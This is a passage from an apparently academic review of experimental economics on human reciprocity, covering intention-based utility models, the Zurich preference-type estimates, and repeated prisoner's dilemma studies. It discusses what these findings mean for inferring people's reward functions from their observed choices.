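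In the donation game, helping scores $+\tfrac12$ for kindness and refusing scores $-\tfrac12$. If Ana and Ben choose at the same time and she expects him to help, her utility is $2 + \tfrac12 \times 1\tfrac12 = 2.75$ from helping and $3 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 3.25$ from refusing. So she refuses, even though she likes returning kindness. With all the payoffs divided by ten, helping is worth $0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95$ and refusing only $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so she helps. At these lower stakes, she still refuses if she expects Ben to refuse.

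With small stakes, then, the game has two equilibria in which both players' expectations are correct, one where both help and one where both refuse. Rabin proves more generally that when payoffs are small, the equilibria are roughly the outcomes in which both players help each other as much as they can or both hurt each other as much as they can. When payoffs are large, they are roughly the equilibria of the same game without concern for fairness. So an observer who knew Ana's utility function exactly could still be unable to predict her move without knowing what she expects from Ben.

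So far, the kindness of each move has not depended on anyone's beliefs, but it does when players move in sequence, the case that Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) added. Suppose there is one round, Ben moves first, and Ana sees his move before she chooses. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, Ben's kindness is the payoff he believes he is giving Ana, minus the midpoint of the highest and lowest payoffs he believes he could give her. If he refuses, he expects her to refuse too, which leaves her with 0.

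- If Ben helps and expects nothing back, he believes he is leaving Ana with 3. The midpoint is 1.5, so his kindness is 1.5.
- If he helps and counts on her to help him in return, he believes he is leaving her with 2. The midpoint is 1, so his kindness is 1.

The log shows that Ben helped Ana but not whether she thinks he expected repayment, and her response may depend on that belief. Her utility is her own payoff plus the product of three terms: her kindness to Ben, his kindness to her as she sees it, and a constant for how much she cares about reciprocity. In this example, the constant is 0.3. Returning his help gives her a payoff of 2 and is a kindness of 1.5, while keeping the money gives her a payoff of 3 and is a kindness of −1.5. If she thinks he expected nothing, she sees his kindness as 1.5, so returning the help is worth $2 + 0.3 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \approx 2.68$, more than the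 2.33 from keeping everything. If she thinks he was counting on repayment, she sees his kindness as only 1, so returning the help is worth 2.45, less than the 2.55 from keeping everything.

Her reward thus depends on what she believes Ben believed about her. Adding past moves to the state solved the earlier problem with Markov rewards, but it solves this one only if her beliefs follow from those moves by a rule that the observer knows. The assumption of equilibrium supplies such a rule, because it requires everyone's beliefs to match what people actually do. In this example, though, they can match only if Ana sometimes returns the help and sometimes doesn't. If she always returned it, Ben would expect it, his help would be less kind, and she would stop. If she never did, his help would be kinder and she would start. In equilibrium she returns it with probability 7/9, or about 78%. An observer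 who fitted a Boltzmann model to this behavior would probably mistake the 22% of cases in which she doesn't return it for noise.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006) developed another version, in which an unequal outcome can provoke some response even when the partner had no choice. This fits the finding that 18% of responders rejected an offer the proposer was forced to make. Cox and colleagues object that all the models based on beliefs about intentions are complex and have many equilibria, which makes them impractical for most applications. They introduced the emotional state partly to avoid these problems.

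Some evidence also suggests that people care less about intentions than these models imply. Malmendier and colleagues cite an experiment by Malmendier and Schmidt in which people repaid gifts even when the giver's only purpose was to get something in return. Such a gift isn't kind in Rabin's sense and isn't evidence of a kind giver in Levine's model, so repaying it looks more like meeting an obligation. If that is how most people reciprocate, a log of past moves would be enough after all.

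### Punishing by degrees

The belief-based models share a structure that Nicklisch and Wolff found a way to test. In each model, a person's utility is their own income plus the product of three factors, which are how much they care about reciprocity, how kind the other person was, and how kind the response is. The first two factors are fixed by the time the person responds. If the other person was even slightly unkind, more punishment therefore always raises utility, apart from what it costs the punisher. If extra punishment is free, the person should punish as hard as they can.

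In their version of the ultimatum game, a proposer offered part of €12. A responder who rejected the offer received a fixed fraction of it (half in one treatment, a quarter in the other) and then set the proposer's payoff at any level from zero to whatever was left. Setting this payoff cost the responder nothing. The 153 responders said what they would do for each possible offer, in random order, and could not look back at their earlier answers. The standard reciprocity models predict that a responder who rejects a low offer leaves the proposer with nothing. A responder who dislikes inequality should leave the proposer with as much as the responder receives.

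The reciprocity models accounted for only 18 to 38% of the observations, depending on the experimental treatment. Inequality aversion accounted for 16 to 17%, and pure self-interest for less than 10%. Many of the remaining responders varied their punishment, leaving the proposer with more when the offer was better. Punishing cost them nothing, so something other than cost must have limited how much they punished.

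The same warning applies to the simple history-dependent reward for Ana, which is linear in her partners' payoffs. If her weight on someone fell below zero, she would want to take everything from them whenever she could do so for free. An observer who had only seen her make choices where punishment was costly might not notice that the model was wrong.

### Measuring reciprocity in games without a future

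Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, measured reciprocity and distributional concerns in the same people. They write utility as

$$U = (1-w)\,\Pi_{\text{own}} + w\,\Pi_{\text{other}}, \qquad w = \alpha s + \beta r + \gamma k + \eta v$$

The variables $s$, $r$, $k$ and $v$ each equal 1 or 0. $s$ is 1 when the person is behind (has less than the other person), and $r$ is 1 when they are ahead. $k$ is 1 if the other person has just been kind, and $v$ is 1 if the other person has just been unkind. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ordinary weights on the other person's payoff when behind and ahead, while $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are the changes in weight after kind and unkind treatment. (Bruhin and colleagues write $\eta$ as $\delta$. Their $\beta$ and $\gamma$ do not refer to choice noise or discounting.) Kindness and unkindness depend only on what the other person did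 and could have done, so the formula does not include beliefs about beliefs.

The subjects were students in Zurich. In each of 39 dictator games, they chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and an anonymous partner, who had no say. The trade-off between the two payoffs varied from game to game. In 78 reciprocity games, subjects faced the same choices but learned what the partner had given up to make the choice possible. The partner's move was kind in half of these games and unkind in the other half.

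In one of the kind games, the partner could have taken a division with 550 points for the subject and 530 for himself. Instead, he let the subject choose between 1,050 for the subject and 270 for the partner, or 690 and 390. Both options gave the subject more and the partner less than the division he passed up. In one of the unkind games, the partner passed up 590 for the subject and 880 for himself. The subject then had to choose between 450 for the subject and 1,020 for the partner, or 210 and 720. Subjects who chose the second option gave up 240 points to punish the partner by 300.

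The payoffs on offer were the same with and without the partner's move, so a change in the subject's choice had to be a response to that move. Subjects could not have been investing in later returns, because Bruhin and colleagues drew three choices at random for payment at the end and matched each with a random partner. Subjects also rated a sample of the partner's moves, and the ratings confirmed that they saw the moves as kind or unkind, as the researchers intended.

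Two hundred students took part in February 2010, and 174 came back three months later to make the same 117 choices again. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 who had chosen very inconsistently and analyzed the remaining 160.

On average, the weight on the partner's payoff was 0.261 when the participant was ahead and 0.083 when behind in the first session, and 0.245 and 0.098 in the second, three months later. Unkind treatment reduced the weight by 0.042 in the first session and 0.043 in the second. Kind treatment increased it by 0.072 in the first session but only 0.029 in the second, the only statistically significant change among these preferences.

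### What a change in weight does to choices

Bruhin and colleagues report that the average subject will pay about 33 cents to give another person $1 when ahead, and at most 50 cents after kind treatment. To see how these amounts relate to the weights, suppose a subject can give up $p$ to raise the partner's payoff by 1. This costs $(1-w)p$ in utility and brings in $w$, so it is worth doing when

$$p < \frac{w}{1-w}$$

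A weight of 0.25 gives $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$, and a weight of 0.33 gives $0.33/0.67 = 0.50$. These ratios are the corresponding weights in Ana's formula, where her own payoff always counts in full. The 50-cent figure comes from the first session's estimates. With the second session's estimates, kindness raises the amount to only about 38 cents.

Suppose someone with these preferences is ahead of their partner. If giving the partner a dollar costs 20 cents, they pay whether or not the partner was kind to them. If it costs 70 cents, they refuse either way. How the partner treated them affects their choice only when the price is between 33 and 50 cents. An observer who never sees choices in that range will see no reciprocity in this person, however many choices they record.

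Real choices are noisy, and Bruhin and colleagues model this noise with a form of the Boltzmann rule. Their first-session estimates give predictions for a subject who is ahead and can raise the partner's payoff by 350 points. At a price of 40 cents on the dollar, the predicted chance of giving rises from 45% to 59% after a kindness. At 10 cents it rises from 74% to 82%, and at a full dollar from 6% to 13%. The effect is largest at 40 cents, where the kindness flips the subject's preference, but even there it is far from the all-or-nothing reaction of tit-for-tat.

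In the donation game, helping costs 1 and gives the other player 3, so giving a dollar costs about 33 cents. At that price, the average subject would be almost indifferent about helping when ahead, and a small change in the weight they put on the other player's payoff could determine whether they help. Somebody studying reciprocity with this game might conclude that reciprocity dominates social behavior. If helping cost 1 and gave 10, the same people would mostly help however they had been treated.

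### Three types of people

The averages hide large differences between people. For instance, up to 20% of subjects gave up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's, which someone with the average weights would do only by mistake. Bruhin and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that sorts people into types without defining the types in advance. Three types gave the clearest sorting, and their estimates stayed broadly stable between sessions, unlike those with two or four types. Each cell below gives the first session's estimate and then the second's.

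| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Behindness averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects | 41%, 36% | 47%, 54% | 12%, 10% |
| Weight when behind (α) | 0.159, 0.193 | 0.065, 0.061 | −0.437, −0.328 |
| Weight when ahead (β) | 0.463, 0.494 | 0.130, 0.095 | −0.147, −0.048 |
| Change after kindness (γ) | 0.151, 0.099 | −0.001, −0.005 | 0.170, −0.028 |
| Change after unkindness (η) | −0.053, −0.082 | −0.027, −0.019 | −0.077, −0.015 |

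The strong altruists, roughly 40% of the subjects, will pay 86 cents to give someone $1 when they are ahead and 19 cents when they are behind. After that person has treated them kindly, these amounts rise to $1.59 and 45 cents. The moderate altruists, roughly 50%, will pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. They don't reward kindness, though they respond slightly to unkindness. Nearly all the average positive reciprocity therefore comes from the strong altruists, who were already the most generous.

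The remaining 10% dislike having less than the other person and will pay to reduce the other person's payoff. With a weight of −0.437 on that payoff, the formula in Bruhin and colleagues implies that they would pay $0.437/1.437$, or about 30 cents, to destroy $1. The paper reports 78 cents, which seems to be a slip that comes from dropping the minus sign in the denominator. None of this type's responses to kindness or unkindness is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 9 of the 19 people classified as this type in the first session were classified the same way in the second, compared with 76% of subjects across all types.

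Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type. They argue that earlier studies labeled moderate altruists selfish because those studies didn't offer participants cheap enough ways to help others.

They then used the second session's estimates to predict the same people's behavior in other games. In ten trust games, a partner could take a safe division of 600 points each or trust the subject with 1,200. A trusted subject then decided whether to give up some points so that the partner received 900. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic details explained 5.9% of the variation in the subjects' choices. Adding the prediction from each subject's type raised this to 34.9%. Also adding individual estimates, which used 640 preference parameters instead of 12, raised it only to 37.4%. This is encouraging for reward inference, because an observer who has seen little of a person could start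 from a few types and still predict that person's choices fairly well.

The model also underpredicted reciprocity. Moderately altruistic and behindness-averse subjects repaid trust more often than their estimated weights implied. In a game where a partner could choose 600 points each but took 900 and left the subject 300, both altruistic types paid to punish the partner, although the model predicted that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were much more obvious in these games than in the original choices. If so, the estimates of $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are too low for situations where the partner's kindness or unkindness is obvious.

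### Studies that find no reciprocity

A similar experiment found no evidence of reciprocity. In *The impact of relative position and returns on sacrifice and reciprocity*, Brandts, Fatas and colleagues (2015) analyzed data from 79 subjects, who each faced the same 22 choices between two divisions of money three times. The first time, the partner had no say. The other times, the partner had passed up an alternative that would have been much worse for the subject (kind treatment) or much better (unkind treatment). In one of the kind cases, the partner could have taken 1,000 and left the subject with nothing.

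Brandts and colleagues found that a partner's conduct had no significant effect on the chance that a subject would give something up to help or hurt the partner. They also sorted subjects into types. About 41% were selfish, 28% cared about both payoffs, 12% disliked inequality, 9% were competitive and 11% seemed to choose at random. They allowed for reciprocity in the three types with social preferences, but it was not significant in any of them.

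They suggest two explanations. A partner who hands over the choice may seem to approve of whatever the subject does with it, which would make it easier for the subject to be selfish. Or people may feel less gratitude and anger when they decide in advance how they would respond to a move that the partner may never make. However, Bruhin and colleagues also asked for decisions in advance and did find reciprocity.

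The prices may partly explain why the experiment by Brandts and colleagues found no response to kindness. Giving the partner a dollar cost 25 cents, 33 cents, 50 cents or a dollar, apart from one case in which the sacrifice changed nothing for the partner. Kind or unkind treatment changes the average Zurich subject's choice only at prices between 33 and 50 cents, and the experiment tested none in that range. A moderate altruist who will pay at most 15 cents would never have helped anybody in this experiment and would have looked selfish, as about 41% of the subjects did. Noise and differences between people should still have produced some response to kindness, so the prices can't fully explain its absence, but they make an effect as small as the one in Zurich harder to detect.

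Other results are mixed. Brandts and colleagues list Charness and Rabin (2002) among several studies that found no reciprocity of this kind, and the ultimatum experiment by Falk and colleagues among those that did. The difference between rejection rates of 44.4% and 8.9% in that experiment is too large to dismiss, though the unfairness there was plain.

### Giving because it is hard to refuse

People may also return a favor because they would feel uncomfortable if they didn't. Malmendier and colleagues tested this by letting people avoid the situation. In their basic game, one student received $10 and could share it with another. In the reciprocity versions, the two first played a smaller game in which the future recipient had $2 and could give the other student $1 or keep it all. Neither player knew that a second game would follow, so giving the dollar was not an attempt to earn a reward.

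In half of the conditions, the student with the $10 could exit the game and keep the whole amount, and the recipient would never learn that there had been anything to share. Someone who shares because they care about the recipient has no reason to take this option. The experiment included 283 pairs, each in one condition.

| What the recipient did earlier | Average gift, no exit | Average gift, with exit | Share who took the exit |
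|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no earlier game) | $2.00 | $1.21 | 50% |
| Gave $1 | $2.39 | $1.71 | 32% |
| Kept the $2 | $0.70 | $0.31 | 59% |

The exit reduced giving in every row, including after a kindness. In the basic game, 64% of students shared something when they had no exit, compared with 39% when they could leave. An observer who saw only the version without an exit would overestimate how much these students valued the recipient's welfare.

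This does not mean that reciprocity is only pressure. Malmendier and colleagues fitted a model in which a student who keeps $x$ dollars has utility

$$U(x) = x - (I + E)\,(x-5)^2$$

The internal weight $I$ is the student's own wish to share fairly, and the external weight $E$ is the pressure to do so, which disappears if they take the exit. The estimates imply that if nobody would ever find out, 31% of students would share in the basic game, 52% would share with someone who had been kind, and 16% would share with someone who had not. The average internal weight was 1.9 higher in the kind condition than in the basic game, while the average external weight was almost the same. A model without external pressure put the increase in internal weight at 1.7. Ignoring pressure therefore inflates the estimate of how much people want to share in general, but has little effect on the estimate of how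 much a kindness adds.

The raw data are less conclusive. Without an exit, the extra 39 cents after kind treatment was not statistically significant. The drop of $1.30 after selfish treatment was significant, but a recipient who had kept the $2 was also richer and needed a gift less. When Malmendier and colleagues counted the money from both games together, the significant drop disappeared, possibly because a student could give nothing but could not take back the recipient's $2.

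Eleven treatments that Cox and Deck ran with 692 subjects, described by Cox and colleagues, also hint that an audience matters. Subjects significantly rewarded trust when the experimenters could link choices to individuals, but not under a double-blind procedure that prevented this.

### How large reciprocity is

In the Zurich data, reciprocity affected choices, but less than distributional concerns did. For the average subject, being ahead of the partner rather than behind raised the weight on the partner's payoff by 0.18 in the first session and 0.15 in the second. Having a kind partner rather than an unkind one raised it by 0.11 and 0.07, between half and two thirds as much. Kind treatment, compared with no treatment, had between one fifth and two fifths of the effect of being ahead rather than behind.

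This comparison probably understates reciprocity somewhat. The subjects in Zurich could not avoid their choices, and if pressure affected them as it did the students in the exit experiment, it raised their general willingness to give by more than it raised their response to kindness. The games also tested only mild treatment, in which a stranger gave up a single option. We can't tell from them how someone like Ana would feel about a person who had refused to help her nine times in a row, and the failed predictions suggest that people react more strongly when the partner's intent is clear. On the other hand, the response to kindness fell by more than half in three months, and Brandts and colleagues could not find it at all.

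For reward inference, the two concerns also differ in what the observer has to record. The present state includes who is ahead, so a Markov reward can depend on it. A model with one weight for being ahead, another for being behind, and no memory of how the subject was treated would capture most of what influenced the average subject's choices in Zurich. It would do worst with the strong altruists. By the first session's estimates, strong altruists who are ahead will pay about 69 cents to give a dollar to someone who has just treated them badly, and $1.59 to give it to someone who has just been kind.

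## Repeated games and the difference between valuing reciprocity and using it

Unlike the students in Zurich, most people live among colleagues, neighbors and relatives they will see again, so their everyday behavior reflects both what they value and what they hope to get later. The same is true of behavior in repeated laboratory games. Researchers who study these games usually work out which strategy a person follows before they ask why.

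### Recovering a strategy from play

A strategy specifies a move for every possible history, but an observer sees only the moves made in the histories that occurred. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish two ways to find the whole strategy, which are asking people to state it and inferring it from their choices.

The standard tool for inference is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette proposed in 2011. It is a mixture model, which means that it treats the population as a mix of types. Each type follows one strategy from a list that the researcher draws up, apart from occasional slips. The probability of everything person $i$ did is then

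$$L_i = \sum_k \phi_k\,(1-\varepsilon)^{m_{ik}}\,\varepsilon^{\,n_i-m_{ik}}$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the share of people who follow strategy $k$, $n_i$ is the number of moves the person made, $m_{ik}$ is the number of those moves that agree with strategy $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a slip. The researcher multiplies these probabilities across all participants and searches for the shares and slip rate that maximize the product.

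Suppose the list contains Always Defect, tit-for-tat and Grim, a strategy that helps until either player refuses and then refuses forever. All 20 of Ana's original moves agree with both tit-for-tat and Grim, but only nine agree with Always Defect. The method can rule out Always Defect but can't separate the other two, because Cal never gave Ana an occasion to forgive him. If he then helps in rounds 11 to 20, she refuses once and helps nine times. Tit-for-tat predicts all ten moves, while Grim predicts only the first. With a slip rate of 5%, her new moves are $19^9$, or about 320 billion, times more probable under tit-for-tat than under Grim.

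Calculating how often each person cooperates in each situation, then grouping people with similar rates, can produce groups that don't exist. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) simulated 100 people who each toss a fair coin four times. Grouping the results always produced at least three kinds of coin, with heads coming up about 15%, 50% and 85% of the time. A mixture model, which allows for the chance variation in so few tosses, found a single fair coin.

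*Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) tested the method on people with an experiment that elicited their strategies directly. Most of the strategies they chose were Always Defect, tit-for-tat or Grim. The researchers then applied statistical methods to the round-by-round choices and recovered the strategies fairly well.

Stated strategies are also an imperfect standard. Backhaus and Breitmoser point out that people who state a strategy commit themselves to it for many games, so one decision spreads their risk over hundreds of moves. They may also prefer simple strategies because the payoffs are easier to work out. Both could lead them to state a strategy that differs from how they would play one move at a time.

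The list of strategies is a bigger problem. If it contains only Always Defect and tit-for-tat, the method will assign everyone to one of them, even if nobody plays either. Researchers using different lists have reached very different conclusions about the same people. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55% of participants in one treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser later estimated that 90% of them played semi-grim, a deliberately random strategy. A semi-grim player usually cooperates after both players cooperated, rarely cooperates after both defected, and cooperates at an intermediate rate after only one of them cooperated.

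Backhaus and Breitmoser reanalyzed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. A model with one type that nearly always defects and two semi-grim types, which differ in how often they cooperate in the first round, fitted better than any of 1,046 combinations of non-random strategies. The model did at least as well as those combinations even when the semi-grim types' probabilities of cooperating were fixed at 90% after mutual cooperation, 30% after one-sided cooperation and 10% after mutual defection.

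Whether a player follows tit-for-tat or semi-grim affects what the state has to record for reward inference. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move. A semi-grim player also responds to their own last move, and cooperates 30% of the time both after being refused and after refusing someone who helped. Gratitude should produce a much higher rate in the second case. Backhaus and Breitmoser suggest that people are unsure what to expect after a round in which the players made different moves.

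### One strategy, many possible values

Even a perfectly recovered strategy leaves the person's values open. Let $T$ be the payoff from refusing a partner who helps, $C$ the payoff from mutual help, and $D$ the payoff from mutual refusal. After each round, the game continues with probability $\delta$. Suppose that Ana is selfish and Ben plays Grim. If she always helps him, she can expect

$$C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots = \frac{C}{1-\delta}$$

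If she refuses, she gets $T$ once and $D$ in every later round, for a total of $T + \delta D/(1-\delta)$. Helping is at least as good when

$$C \ge (1-\delta)\,T + \delta D, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \delta^* = \frac{T-C}{T-D}$$

In Ana's game, $T = 3$, $C = 2$ and $D = 0$, so $\delta^*$ is one third. The threshold is the same if Ben plays tit-for-tat. Above this threshold, two selfish players can sustain cooperation. They may also get stuck refusing each other, because neither gains by helping a partner who always refuses.

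Now give Ana a fixed weight $w$ on her partner's payoff. Refusing Ben while he helps is worth $3 - w$ to her, because he loses 1, and mutual help is worth $2 + 2w$. The same steps show that helping pays when

$$w \ge \frac{1-3\delta}{3-\delta}$$

| Chance of another round (δ) | Lowest weight at which Ana keeps helping Ben |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 |

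At $\delta = 0.9$, Ana would still help Ben in every round for the sake of what he gives her, even if each unit he gained felt like a loss of 0.8 to her. Her refusals to help Cal show only that her weight on his payoff is below one third. Her behavior therefore fits any fixed weight from −0.81 to 0.33, as well as a reward that depends on how her partners treat her. An observer who considers each round separately would infer from her help to Ben that her weight on his payoff is above one third, which is wrong for every weight in that range.

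### Taking away the future

Announcing the last round removes the reason to invest, but it can also change what people expect from each other. If Ana and Ben choose at the same time, Ana may refuse in the last round because she thinks Ben will. She would then look selfish even if she would gladly have returned his help.

In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) avoided this problem by having one player move first. Their 180 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 22 points and mutual defection gave each 15. If only one player cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 33. The threshold $\delta^*$ was therefore $11/18$, or about 0.61, just above the continuation probability, so selfish players who knew that everybody was selfish could not have sustained cooperation.

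In the main treatment, with 30 pairs, second movers made four decisions in each round. They said how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the game continued and if this was the last round. They learned which case applied only after deciding. If a second mover returns cooperation when the game continues but not in the last round, a different expectation about the first mover's choice can't be the reason, because that choice is the same in both cases.

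| Second mover's strategy | If the game continues | In the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Defects | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates | 5% |
| Other | Various | Various | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of the second movers' cooperative acts and strong reciprocity for 14%. Reuben and Suetens conclude that most cooperation in repeated games is strategic.

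The 6% figure is a low estimate of how many people reciprocate when no rounds remain, because it includes only those who copied the first mover in both cases. Some in the "other" group also copied the first mover in the last round. Altogether, 21% of second movers' last-round choices were to cooperate if the first mover cooperated, compared with 48% when the game continued. There were only 30 second movers, so 6% is about two people.

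Reciprocating also cost a second mover in the last round 11 points to raise the partner's payoff by 12, or about 92 cents for each dollar the partner received. The average subject in Zurich would pay at most 50 cents, even after being treated kindly. The experiment therefore measures how many people reciprocate at a cost that many reciprocal people would refuse to pay.

Kreps and colleagues argued in 1982 that a few intrinsic reciprocators can still have a large effect on everyone else. A selfish player who thinks that some partners will keep cooperating until someone betrays them can benefit from pretending to be equally loyal. Under simplifying assumptions, Reuben and Suetens calculate that reputation building is profitable in their game if more than 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators. Second movers copied the first mover in 39% of cases when the game continued, but in only 16%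 of last rounds. An observer who saw no last rounds would have had little chance of distinguishing selfish imitators from intrinsic reciprocators.

The experiment also shows that behavior in an ordinary last round can be misleading. Overall cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 of those points to first movers who expected second movers to defect, and 14 to second movers who stopped cooperating once there were no later rounds. If everyone had moved at the same time, an observer could not have separated falling expectations from selfish motives.

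Experimenters can also remove the influence of future meetings by not telling people about them. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, had 196 people in Norway play a trust game in which each player started with 100 units. A sender could give any part of this to a responder, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the responder decided how much to send back. Each sender met four responders in turn and then met the same four again. One group knew about the second meetings from the start, while the other knew only that the experiment had a second part and learned what it was after the first part ended.

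The table shows how often responders who had received money sent back more than the sender had given up.

| | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they would meet again | 73% | 34% |
| Second meeting was a surprise | 53% | 62% |

Knowing about the second meeting raised the rate in the first by 20 points, which is a sign of investment. But more than half of the surprised group returned a profit to the sender, though they knew of no second meeting to plan for. This is far more non-strategic repayment than Reuben and Suetens found. Dislike of inequality may be part of the reason. A responder who receives 180 units from a sender who gave up 60 is ahead by 280 to 40, and someone who dislikes such a gap will send money back whether or not they feel grateful.

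Both groups knew that the second meeting was the last, yet responders returned a profit almost twice as often in the surprised group. Part of this difference comes from whom the senders chose to trust. In the surprised group, a responder who had returned a profit in the first meeting was probably sincere, so senders could avoid the selfish ones. In the other group, selfish responders had often returned a profit in the first meeting to look trustworthy and then kept the money in the second.

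This explanation doesn't account for everything. Johnsen and Kvaløy set out a standard model in which some responders always reciprocate and others are always selfish. The model predicts that at least as many pairs will cooperate at both meetings when they know about the second meeting as when they don't. But 26% of pairs did so when they knew and 35% when they didn't. Johnsen and Kvaløy think that instrumental reciprocity can crowd out intrinsic reciprocity, because people who know they will meet again can neither reward genuine kindness nor show it. We can't tell from their experiment which of these two limits matters more.

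Senders seem to have considered the responders' motives. For each extra unit a responder returned in the first meeting, senders gave 0.37 more in the second if everyone had known the second meeting was coming, and 0.49 more if it was a surprise. Ana might similarly care less about Ben's help if he had an obvious reason to invest in her. A history-dependent reward for Ana would then need to account for both what Ben did and whether he expected to see her again.

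### Trading favors

A person who helps in the last round may be generous to everyone or may be returning a kindness. Cabral and colleagues designed a game in which altruism, returned kindness and selfish investment depend on different things. In each round, the computer proposes a payoff for each of two players. The sum is always positive, but one player's payoff may be negative. Both players must approve the proposal or both get nothing, so a player who accepts a loss does the other a favor.

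An altruist weighs their own loss against the partner's gain, so they accept a larger loss when the partner gains more. A selfish planner cares only about keeping the exchange of favors going. In the equilibrium that Cabral and colleagues derive, a selfish player approves any loss below a fixed cutoff, no matter how much the partner gains, as long as both players have kept to this rule. The cutoff rises with the value of the future and is zero when the future is worth nothing.

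Someone who returns kindness looks at what the partner has done. Cabral and colleagues measure this with a running total. Accepting a loss of 60, when the largest possible loss is 100, adds 0.6 to a player's kindness. Rejecting the same loss subtracts 0.4. Accepting a large loss is therefore very kind, and rejecting a tiny one is very unkind. With $w_i$ as a player's own payoff, $w_j$ as the partner's, and $k_j$ as the partner's kindness so far, the player approves in the simplest version when

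$$w_i + a\,k_j + b\,k_j w_j > 0$$

This is a history-dependent reward. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the partner's past kindness changes the weight on the partner's payoff, and $a$ adds a direct benefit for approving a kind partner's proposals.

The experiment had 132 participants. Each game lasted at least six rounds and then ended at random. In two of the four treatments, the players learned when they reached the last round. In a 2011 draft, Cabral and colleagues classified 74.2% of participants as strictly selfish, 19.2% as having some altruistic concerns and 3.7% as taking kindness into account.

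The abstract of the 2014 journal version gives none of these percentages, which is a reason not to quote the last one as the share of people who value reciprocity. In that abstract, Cabral and colleagues still conclude that selfish, forward-looking reciprocity broadly explains the sacrifices, but they also report "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior."

The classification in the draft also depends on how Cabral and colleagues measure kindness. They use a running total, which would poorly fit a player who remembers only the partner's most recent favor or who never forgives one particular refusal, and such a player could end up in another category. They considered using only the last round but rejected it because a partner who accepts a gain or turns down a huge loss reveals little about how kind they are. They also thought the players' histories, which averaged about ten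 rounds, were too short to support more complicated measures.

### Whether kinder people cooperate more

Researchers can also measure people's values in one game and test whether those values predict behavior in another. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) studied 278 people, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area. They played a series of repeated games like Ana's, with a 7/8 chance of another round. Helping cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Afterwards, each participant could share $6 with a stranger who would take part later.

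In a game of this type, $\delta^*$ is the cost of helping divided by the benefit. For the lowest benefit this is 0.67, which is below 7/8, so selfish players could have sustained cooperation without errors. But the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and players couldn't tell whether a partner's refusal was deliberate. With these errors, the only equilibrium at the lowest benefit was for everyone to refuse, while the other three treatments had equilibria with some cooperation.

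At the lowest benefit, people who gave the stranger something cooperated roughly 40% of the time, compared with 24% for those who gave nothing. In the other treatments the estimates were about 59% and 55%, not a significant difference. People who gave nothing were slightly less likely to play Always Defect in those treatments, perhaps because they saw that cooperating earned them more. Dreber and colleagues conclude that long-term self-interest is the main reason for cooperation in repeated games and that altruism matters when self-interest doesn't support cooperation.

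The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak. When Dreber and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of generosity differed between the treatments, the difference was significant only after they controlled for personal characteristics such as age and gender. Giving to a stranger also measures unconditional generosity, so it may miss people who give nothing to a stranger but would repay a favor.

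In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) used a more relevant measure. Their 1,074 participants first played a single prisoner's dilemma and said what they would do if the other player had already cooperated or defected. Cooperating always cost €10 and gave the other player €15, so a person with one fixed weight on the other's payoff should make the same choice in both cases. But 44% cooperated after cooperation and only 7% after defection. This is strong evidence against the fixed-weight model, but not conclusive evidence of reciprocity. People who hate being behind would also make this distinction, because returning cooperation leaves both players with €15, while cooperating with a defector leaves the cooperator with nothing and the defector with €25.

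Kölle and colleagues called the 44% prosocial and the rest selfish. They put people into groups of a single type or a mix of both, and had them play 20 repeated games with changing partners from their own group. The threshold $\delta^*$ was 0.67. The table gives the average rate of cooperation in the first round of each game.

| Group | δ = 0.6, group type announced | δ = 0.6, not announced | δ = 0.8, announced |
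|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 72% | 68% | 85% |
| Mixed | 35% | 46% | 67% |
| Selfish | 18% | 22% | 40% |

These results are consistent with both motives. When the chance of another round rose above the threshold, cooperation in selfish groups more than doubled, as expected if some members were cooperating for future gain. But prosocial groups still cooperated about twice as often as selfish groups at $\delta = 0.8$, where self-interest alone could have supported cooperation. This suggests that values still matter when the future is important enough to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish people.

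The mixed groups help explain why earlier studies found so little effect of values. About half of their members were prosocial, but when Kölle and colleagues applied the strategy frequency method to the announced groups at $\delta = 0.6$, they estimated that Always Defect made up 68% of play in mixed groups, compared with 70% in selfish groups and 26% in prosocial groups. People willing to return cooperation apparently stop offering it when they expect many partners not to return it. An observer who saw them only in a mixed group would probably infer that they didn't care about others.

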